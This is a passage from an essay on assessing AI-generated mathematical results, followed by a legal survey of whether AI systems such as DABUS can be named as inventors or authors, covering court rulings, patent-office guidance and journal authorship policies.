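These models also learn from more than published text. A computer can check a formal proof, so a company can train a model on the model's own successes and failures, much as AlphaGo Zero learned from its own games. Some of the ideas a model recombines may therefore come from that practice, in which case a literature search would not find them.

### Telling retrieval from a new idea

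Retrieval is the easiest possibility to rule out. Specialists can search the literature for an earlier solution, though the October 2025 episode shows that they cannot rely on a list of open problems instead. It also helps if the first known solution appeared after the model's training data was collected. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, which used problems that its contributors had solved but whose proofs they had never published. The models therefore could not have copied the proofs from the literature. In the project's second round, referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems on 7 of the 10 problems.

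Repeated runs provide weaker evidence. On a first reading, Astra's six disproofs of the conjecture about colouring networks contained three distinct arguments. A model reproducing a stored proof would be more likely to give the same argument each time.

Recognising recombination requires tracing each part of a proof to its source, as Alexeev and colleagues did for problem 1196. For Navier–Stokes, this tracing leads to papers by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Researchers could directly test how much the agents relied on those papers by removing them from the training text and the stored internet, then running the search again. This would be very expensive because it would require training a new model, and other papers that discuss the same method would also have to be removed.

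There is no similar test for whether an idea is new. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that even a famous problem may be solved by a small change to existing methods that everybody had missed, and that experts may need time to tell whether this has happened. The most useful signs of a new idea are that specialists had looked in the right area without finding it, and that it then works on problems other than the one it came from. Both are true of the idea used to solve Problem 1196. For most of the 722 manuscripts, it is too early to know.

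### Recording what people and models did

In a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao complained that most evidence about AI in mathematics did not come from controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom list the four gaps he identified. Companies announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost. They do not say how much people guided the model, and it is often unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature. A report that filled these gaps would include the number of attempts, the cost, the full prompts and conversations, and the earlier work the proof resembles.

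Alexeev and colleagues come close to this in the disclosure at the end of their paper. They name the model behind each main result that AI helped to prove, identify the remarks that came from GPT, and say what people contributed to one of the joint proofs. But they do not separate the human and AI contributions to every proof, and for some theorems they say only that a model "helped".

Tao also divides solving a problem into generating a proof, verifying it, and digesting it, which means explaining it clearly and relating it to other work. For problem 1196, GPT-5.4 Pro generated the proof in under two hours and Gauss helped to verify it. Eight authors and other contributors spent several weeks digesting it, and their paper was still unfinished when they released it in May. This division is more informative than a percentage split like Lenat's 60/40, because readers can check each part against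 a transcript, a Lean file or a draft.

Tao's three parts leave out the choice of problem. Erdős had posed the problem in nearly all these cases, and Adamczewski and Bloom acknowledge that their test measures only the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They cite the mathematician Litt, who often finds it much harder to work out which lemmas (intermediate results) he needs than to prove them. A transcript can show who first stated each lemma, but tracing the original question requires looking further back, in this case to a 1966 paper.

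## DABUS: can a program be named as inventor or author?

The mathematicians who wrote up the proof of problem 1196 could describe GPT-5.4 Pro's part in it however they thought fair. Patent applicants have less freedom, because they must name an inventor and the law limits who that can be. In 2018 the American technologist Stephen Thaler began applying for patents on two inventions that he said his program, DABUS, had made by itself. Courts in several countries refused to accept DABUS as the inventor, and none of them examined whether it had invented anything.

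### Thaler's account of DABUS

One invention is a food or drink container with a fractal shape, in which similar bumps and hollows recur at several scales. The other is a beacon that flashes in a new way to attract attention in an emergency. DABUS stands for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", although the Federal Circuit's *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022) gives the last word as "Science".

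The Federal Court of Australia's *Commissioner of Patents v Thaler* (2022) quotes Thaler's description of how DABUS works. He says it contains many neural networks that link themselves into chains representing ideas and their consequences. Some networks, which he calls "hot buttons", hold memories of important consequences, and DABUS strengthens or weakens a chain when the chain connects to a hot button. It expresses the ideas in a kind of pidgin that people can read. The court pointed out that this description was not in evidence.

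If the description is right, the hot buttons perform much of the function of an evaluator, and whoever chose their memories also chose part of the objective. Thaler said that he had not built DABUS to solve any particular problem and had trained it only in general knowledge of the field. He also said that DABUS, not a person, had recognised that its ideas were new and important. That is a large claim, since physicists took several days to recognise what Melvin had found. Checking it would require the training data and a record of the run.

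The courts had no reason to check Thaler's account of how the inventions were made. The US patent office did not challenge it, and in Australia both sides agreed that he was not the inventor. The Australian judges added that who counts as an inventor is a question of law, so the parties could not settle it by agreement. The UK Supreme Court's *Thaler v Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (2023) states that nobody had ever investigated whether DABUS created the inventions, so a human might have.

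### Why the courts refused

The Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patents, decided the case on the wording of the Patent Act and said it did not need to consider the nature of invention. The Act defines an inventor as the "individual" who invented or discovered something. The Supreme Court had already held, in a case about another statute, that "individual" ordinarily means a human being. The Act also requires a sworn statement about what the inventor believes "himself or herself" to be.

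Thaler pointed out that the Act lets "whoever" invents something obtain a patent, and that elsewhere it uses the same word to include companies. The court answered that a company can infringe a patent without being able to invent anything. Thaler also relied on a rule that how an invention was made must not affect whether it can be patented. The court took that rule to concern whether an invention is obvious, not who the inventor is. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

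British law defines the inventor as the "actual deviser" of the invention. It allows a patent to go to the inventor, to someone with a prior legal claim, such as an employer, or to a successor of either, "and to no other person". The UK Supreme Court held that DABUS could not be the deviser because it was not a person. Thaler argued that he owned its inventions anyway, just as a farmer who owns a cow owns its calf. The judges replied that this doctrine covers physical property that produces more physical property, not ideas such as one for a container. In the court below, Lord Justice Birss had agreed that a machine could not be an inventor but would have let the applications proceed, because Thaler had honestly stated what he believed and the patent office had no duty to verify it.

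In the European Patent Office's *J 0008/20 (Designation of inventor/DABUS)* (2021), the appeal board reasoned that the rule on naming an inventor exists mainly to give inventors rights and protect them. Naming something that cannot hold rights does not serve that purpose. Thaler could not be DABUS's successor either, since DABUS had no rights to pass on. But the board agreed with him that how an invention was made apparently plays no role in whether it is patentable. It accepted that nobody might therefore have a right to some patentable inventions, and left that problem to legislators.

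Thaler won once in Australia. In 2021 a single judge reasoned that "inventor" is a word like "computer", which used to mean a person who computes and now means a machine. He thought accepting machine inventors would encourage innovation. Five judges of the Federal Court of Australia reversed his decision the following year. They held that every route to a patent in the Australian statute starts from a human inventor, and warned against reading a desirable policy into a law and then calling it the law's purpose. The High Court of Australia refused leave to appeal in November 2022.

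South Africa granted Thaler a patent with DABUS as the inventor, and he cited this in the American case. However, The IPKat's *No take-backs for Thaler on AI inventorship claim* (2025) notes that South Africa does not examine inventorship claims in applications of this kind, so the grant is weak evidence that a program can legally be an inventor.

### Thaler names himself

At the UK hearing, Lord Kitchin repeatedly asked why Thaler had not simply named himself. Thaler's counsel, Ryan Abbott, replied that this would have been dishonest, according to Managing IP's *UK Supreme Court wrestles with inventorship at DABUS showdown*. The court said in its judgment that the outcome might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be an inventor who used DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

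Two days after losing, Thaler named himself as inventor on a related application, but the same papers still said that DABUS had conceived the inventions autonomously. In *Stephen Thaler v The Comptroller-General of Patents, Designs and Trade Marks* (High Court of England and Wales, 2025), the judge called his statement of belief "obviously defective". Thaler complained that he was being treated worse for being open, and the judge accepted that an applicant who did not mention the AI would have faced no objection. The British system thus gives applicants a reason to hide how much a program did.

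Other courts were more accommodating. In 2024 Germany's Federal Supreme Court let Thaler name himself as the inventor and add that he had prompted DABUS to generate the invention. In 2025 a Swiss court held that he was an inventor because he had supplied data and training and had recognised the output as an invention. So Thaler can be the inventor in Germany and Switzerland, but his British application failed, although DABUS played the same part in each case.

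These decisions therefore do not show what DABUS did. Courts can decide who may hold a right or bear a duty without identifying what caused a result. A company can own a patent and pay damages for infringing one, though nobody thinks the company itself had an idea. The British and American courts assumed that DABUS had produced the ideas and still held that it could not be an inventor.

### Conception

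Under American patent law, inventorship depends on who conceived the invention. Akin Gump's *Federal Circuit Confirms 'Inventor' Must Be Human, Not AI* quotes the patent office's manual, which says that a person who does not contribute to conception is not an inventor. The courts define conception as forming in the mind a "definite and permanent idea of the complete and operative invention". The idea must be clear enough for someone with ordinary skill to put it into practice without extensive research.

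An inventor does not have to know that an idea will work. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr Laboratories* (1994), an appeals court held that a drug company's scientists had conceived of using AZT to treat HIV before government researchers tested it for them. But an inventor must do more than want a result, so someone who only asks for a drug that stops HIV has not conceived of AZT.

This test is awkward to apply to optimisation programs such as the one that produced NASA's evolved antenna. Before the run, the engineers had a specification, but none of them had the bent wire in mind, so nobody had conceived it. Afterwards they could read off every bend, which gave them a complete and definite idea, but it is unclear whether learning an idea from a program counts as forming it. A person who learns of an invention from somebody else is not its inventor, because the other person is, but that reasoning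 does not apply here because no other person had the idea first.

The law on accidental discoveries supports the engineers' claim to be inventors. In 1938 Roy Plunkett, a chemist at DuPont, opened a cylinder that should have contained a gas and found a white powder, now known as Teflon. He had not conceived it beforehand, but the patent names him as the inventor. American courts accept that in unpredictable fields such as chemistry, conception may be complete only when the experiment succeeds. By analogy, an engineer might conceive the antenna when she sees the design and understands that it works.

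The analogy is imperfect, because Plunkett had to find out what the powder was and what it could do, while the antenna program produced exact dimensions and a score. The NASA engineers had already contributed by choosing a single arm and deciding how much each direction mattered. Krenn's group would have a stronger claim to the general method they developed from Melvin's experiment, which took a good deal of further thought. Thaler's claim is the weakest, based on his own account. He told the patent office that anyone skilled in the field could have turned DABUS's output into working products, which implies that the idea was complete before it reached him.

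The Federal Circuit did not have to decide whether an AI system can contribute to conception. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Circuit Rules That Under the Patent Act an Inventor Must Be* (2022) notes that the court left the question open.

### A patent for evolved controllers

Before DABUS, applicants had patented results found by programs without asking whether a program could be named as inventor. In January 2005 the US patent office granted Martin Keane, John Koza and Matthew Streeter a patent for controllers found by genetic programming, Koza's kind of evolutionary search.

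A controller keeps something close to a target, as a car's cruise control does with speed. The standard type adds three terms, which depend on the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. Engineers must choose a constant for each term, and they had published rules for doing so in 1942 and 1995. The search found rules that performed better, partly by evolving corrections to the 1995 rules, and it also found controllers with a different structure.

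The patent names only the three men. Abbott reported in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (2016) that, according to Koza, a lawyer had advised the team to consider themselves the inventors even though a computer had created the whole invention. A 1998 patent likewise names Thaler as the sole inventor of a system that he later credited to an earlier program, the Creativity Machine.

Keane, Koza and Streeter had a reasonable claim to be named as inventors. They chose the problem, set up the search, gave it good prior art to improve on, and recognised that the results were better. But they probably did not have a definite idea of the new rules before the computer printed them. Nobody had to decide whether that mattered, because the patent office normally accepts the inventors named on the application.

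### The American guidance of 2024 and 2025

In February 2024 the US patent office published guidance on inventions made with the help of AI. It borrowed the test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998) that courts use for joint inventors. Each person named had to make a significant contribution to the invention, one that was not trivial compared with the whole and that went beyond explaining what was already known.

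Under the guidance, someone might qualify as an inventor by writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution, by experimenting with the output, or by designing or training the program for a specific problem. Keane and his colleagues would have had a good case on the last of these grounds. Posing a problem to a program, owning the program, or merely recognising that its output was useful was not enough.

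The office replaced the guidance in November 2025. The new guidance treats an AI system as a tool, like laboratory equipment or a research database. The *Pannu* test applies only when two or more people may be joint inventors, because a program cannot be a joint inventor. When a person works alone with a program, the office asks the usual question, whether that person conceived the invention.

On paper this is stricter for that person. In 2024 she had to have made a significant contribution, but now she needs a definite idea of the complete invention. In practice it may be more lenient, because calling the program a tool encourages people to attribute everything it produces to its user. The office also presumes that the named inventors are the right ones. A rival who wants to invalidate a valuable patent has more reason than the office to check who conceived the invention, so the courts will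 probably have to decide what "conceived" means when the idea first appeared in a program's output.

### Copyright in a machine's picture

Thaler also applied to register copyright in a picture called *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, naming the Creativity Machine as its author and himself as its owner. The US Copyright Office refused, and a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025).

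The Copyright Act does not define "author", so the judges looked at what its provisions imply about authors. An author can own property, and transferring copyright requires a signature. Copyright usually lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, and an author's rights can pass to a widow, widower or children. None of these provisions makes sense for a machine, and the judges noted that the Act treats machines as things authors use.

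Thaler's best argument relied on the rule for works made for hire. When an employee writes a manual as part of her job, the Copyright Act treats the employer as its author, even if the employer is a company. Thaler argued that if a company can be an author, authors need not be human. The court replied that the Act merely says such an employer is "considered" the author, and that a human being must still have created the work. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and used the machine. The court would not consider this argument because he had told the Copyright Office that the machine had worked alone. The case ended in March 2026, when the Supreme Court declined to hear it.

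The case did not decide how much a person must do to be the author of a picture made with a program. Britain has had a rule for computer-generated works since 1988. If a work has no human author, the law treats the person who made the arrangements necessary for its creation as its author. That person may have contributed nothing to how the work looks. In 2024 the British government began consulting on whether to abolish the rule.

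### Journals and arXiv

Scientific authorship is mostly a matter of custom, and some researchers have credited their machines. The mathematician Doron Zeilberger has for decades listed his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, a few papers named it as an author, including an editorial in a nursing journal that later removed ChatGPT from the byline.

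*Nature* announced in January 2023 that it would not accept a language model as an author, because authors are accountable for their work and a program cannot be. arXiv, where physicists and mathematicians post papers before publication, adopted a similar policy that month. It tells authors not to list such programs as co-authors and holds everyone who signs a paper responsible for all its contents, however they were generated.

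The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors sets the most explicit conditions for authorship. An author must have contributed substantially to the work, helped to write or revise the paper, approved the final version, and agreed to answer for its accuracy. A language model could arguably meet the first two. It cannot meet the last, because nobody can question it about a suspect result a year later and hold it to its answer, or penalise it if the data turn out to be false.

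Journals do list authors who died before publication and can no longer answer for their work, but those people could have been held to account while they were alive, and their co-authors can usually vouch for the work. Authorship under the rule does not depend on who had the idea, so a scientist who supplied the central insight but refused to take responsibility for the paper could not be an author. Researchers can credit a program in the acknowledgements, as Melvin's users did, or in a statement of what it contributed.

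### The machine, the user, the developer or nobody

The main argument for naming the machine is honesty. If Thaler's account is true, naming any human as the inventor on his applications would have been false. Abbott has also argued that letting people take credit for a machine's inventions devalues the work of human inventors. But a program gains nothing from being named, and it cannot sign an assignment or defend its claim against a rival. The applicant can describe the program's role elsewhere in the application, as the European Patent Office pointed out.

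Naming the user is the easiest solution. The user usually chose the question, paid for the search and can sign the forms. The same board knew of no European case law that would prevent the user or owner of a machine from naming himself as inventor. But the user may have done almost nothing beyond asking for the invention, as when someone types "design a better container" and files whatever comes out.

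Developers have a good claim to credit for a program's results when they build it for one problem, as the NASA team did. Their claim is much weaker for a general program, which is more like a microscope, whose maker gets no credit for what biologists discover with it. If the company that trained a language model were the inventor of everything its customers found with it, the company would receive credit for ideas none of its staff had seen, and few customers would use the model for research.

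The remaining possibility is that nobody is the inventor and anyone may use the result. This is attractive where the search is quick, because a patent would give one person a long monopoly on something that others could find in an afternoon. It is less attractive for a drug, where the search may cost little but the trials are expensive. Thaler argued that refusing such patents would discourage innovation and disclosure. The Federal Circuit called his policy arguments speculative, which was fair on the evidence he gave, but a company that cannot patent a design produced by a program may keep it secret or falsely name an employee as the inventor.

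Most of these proposals assume that ownership must come from the person who gets the credit. Patent law already separates the two for employees, since an engineer can have a right to be named in a patent that belongs to her employer. Legislators could separate them for programs too, by letting an applicant state that an invention had no human inventor and by specifying who owns it. They would have to choose among the candidates the Federal Court of Australia listed, including the machine's owner, the software's developer and the person who supplied the data.
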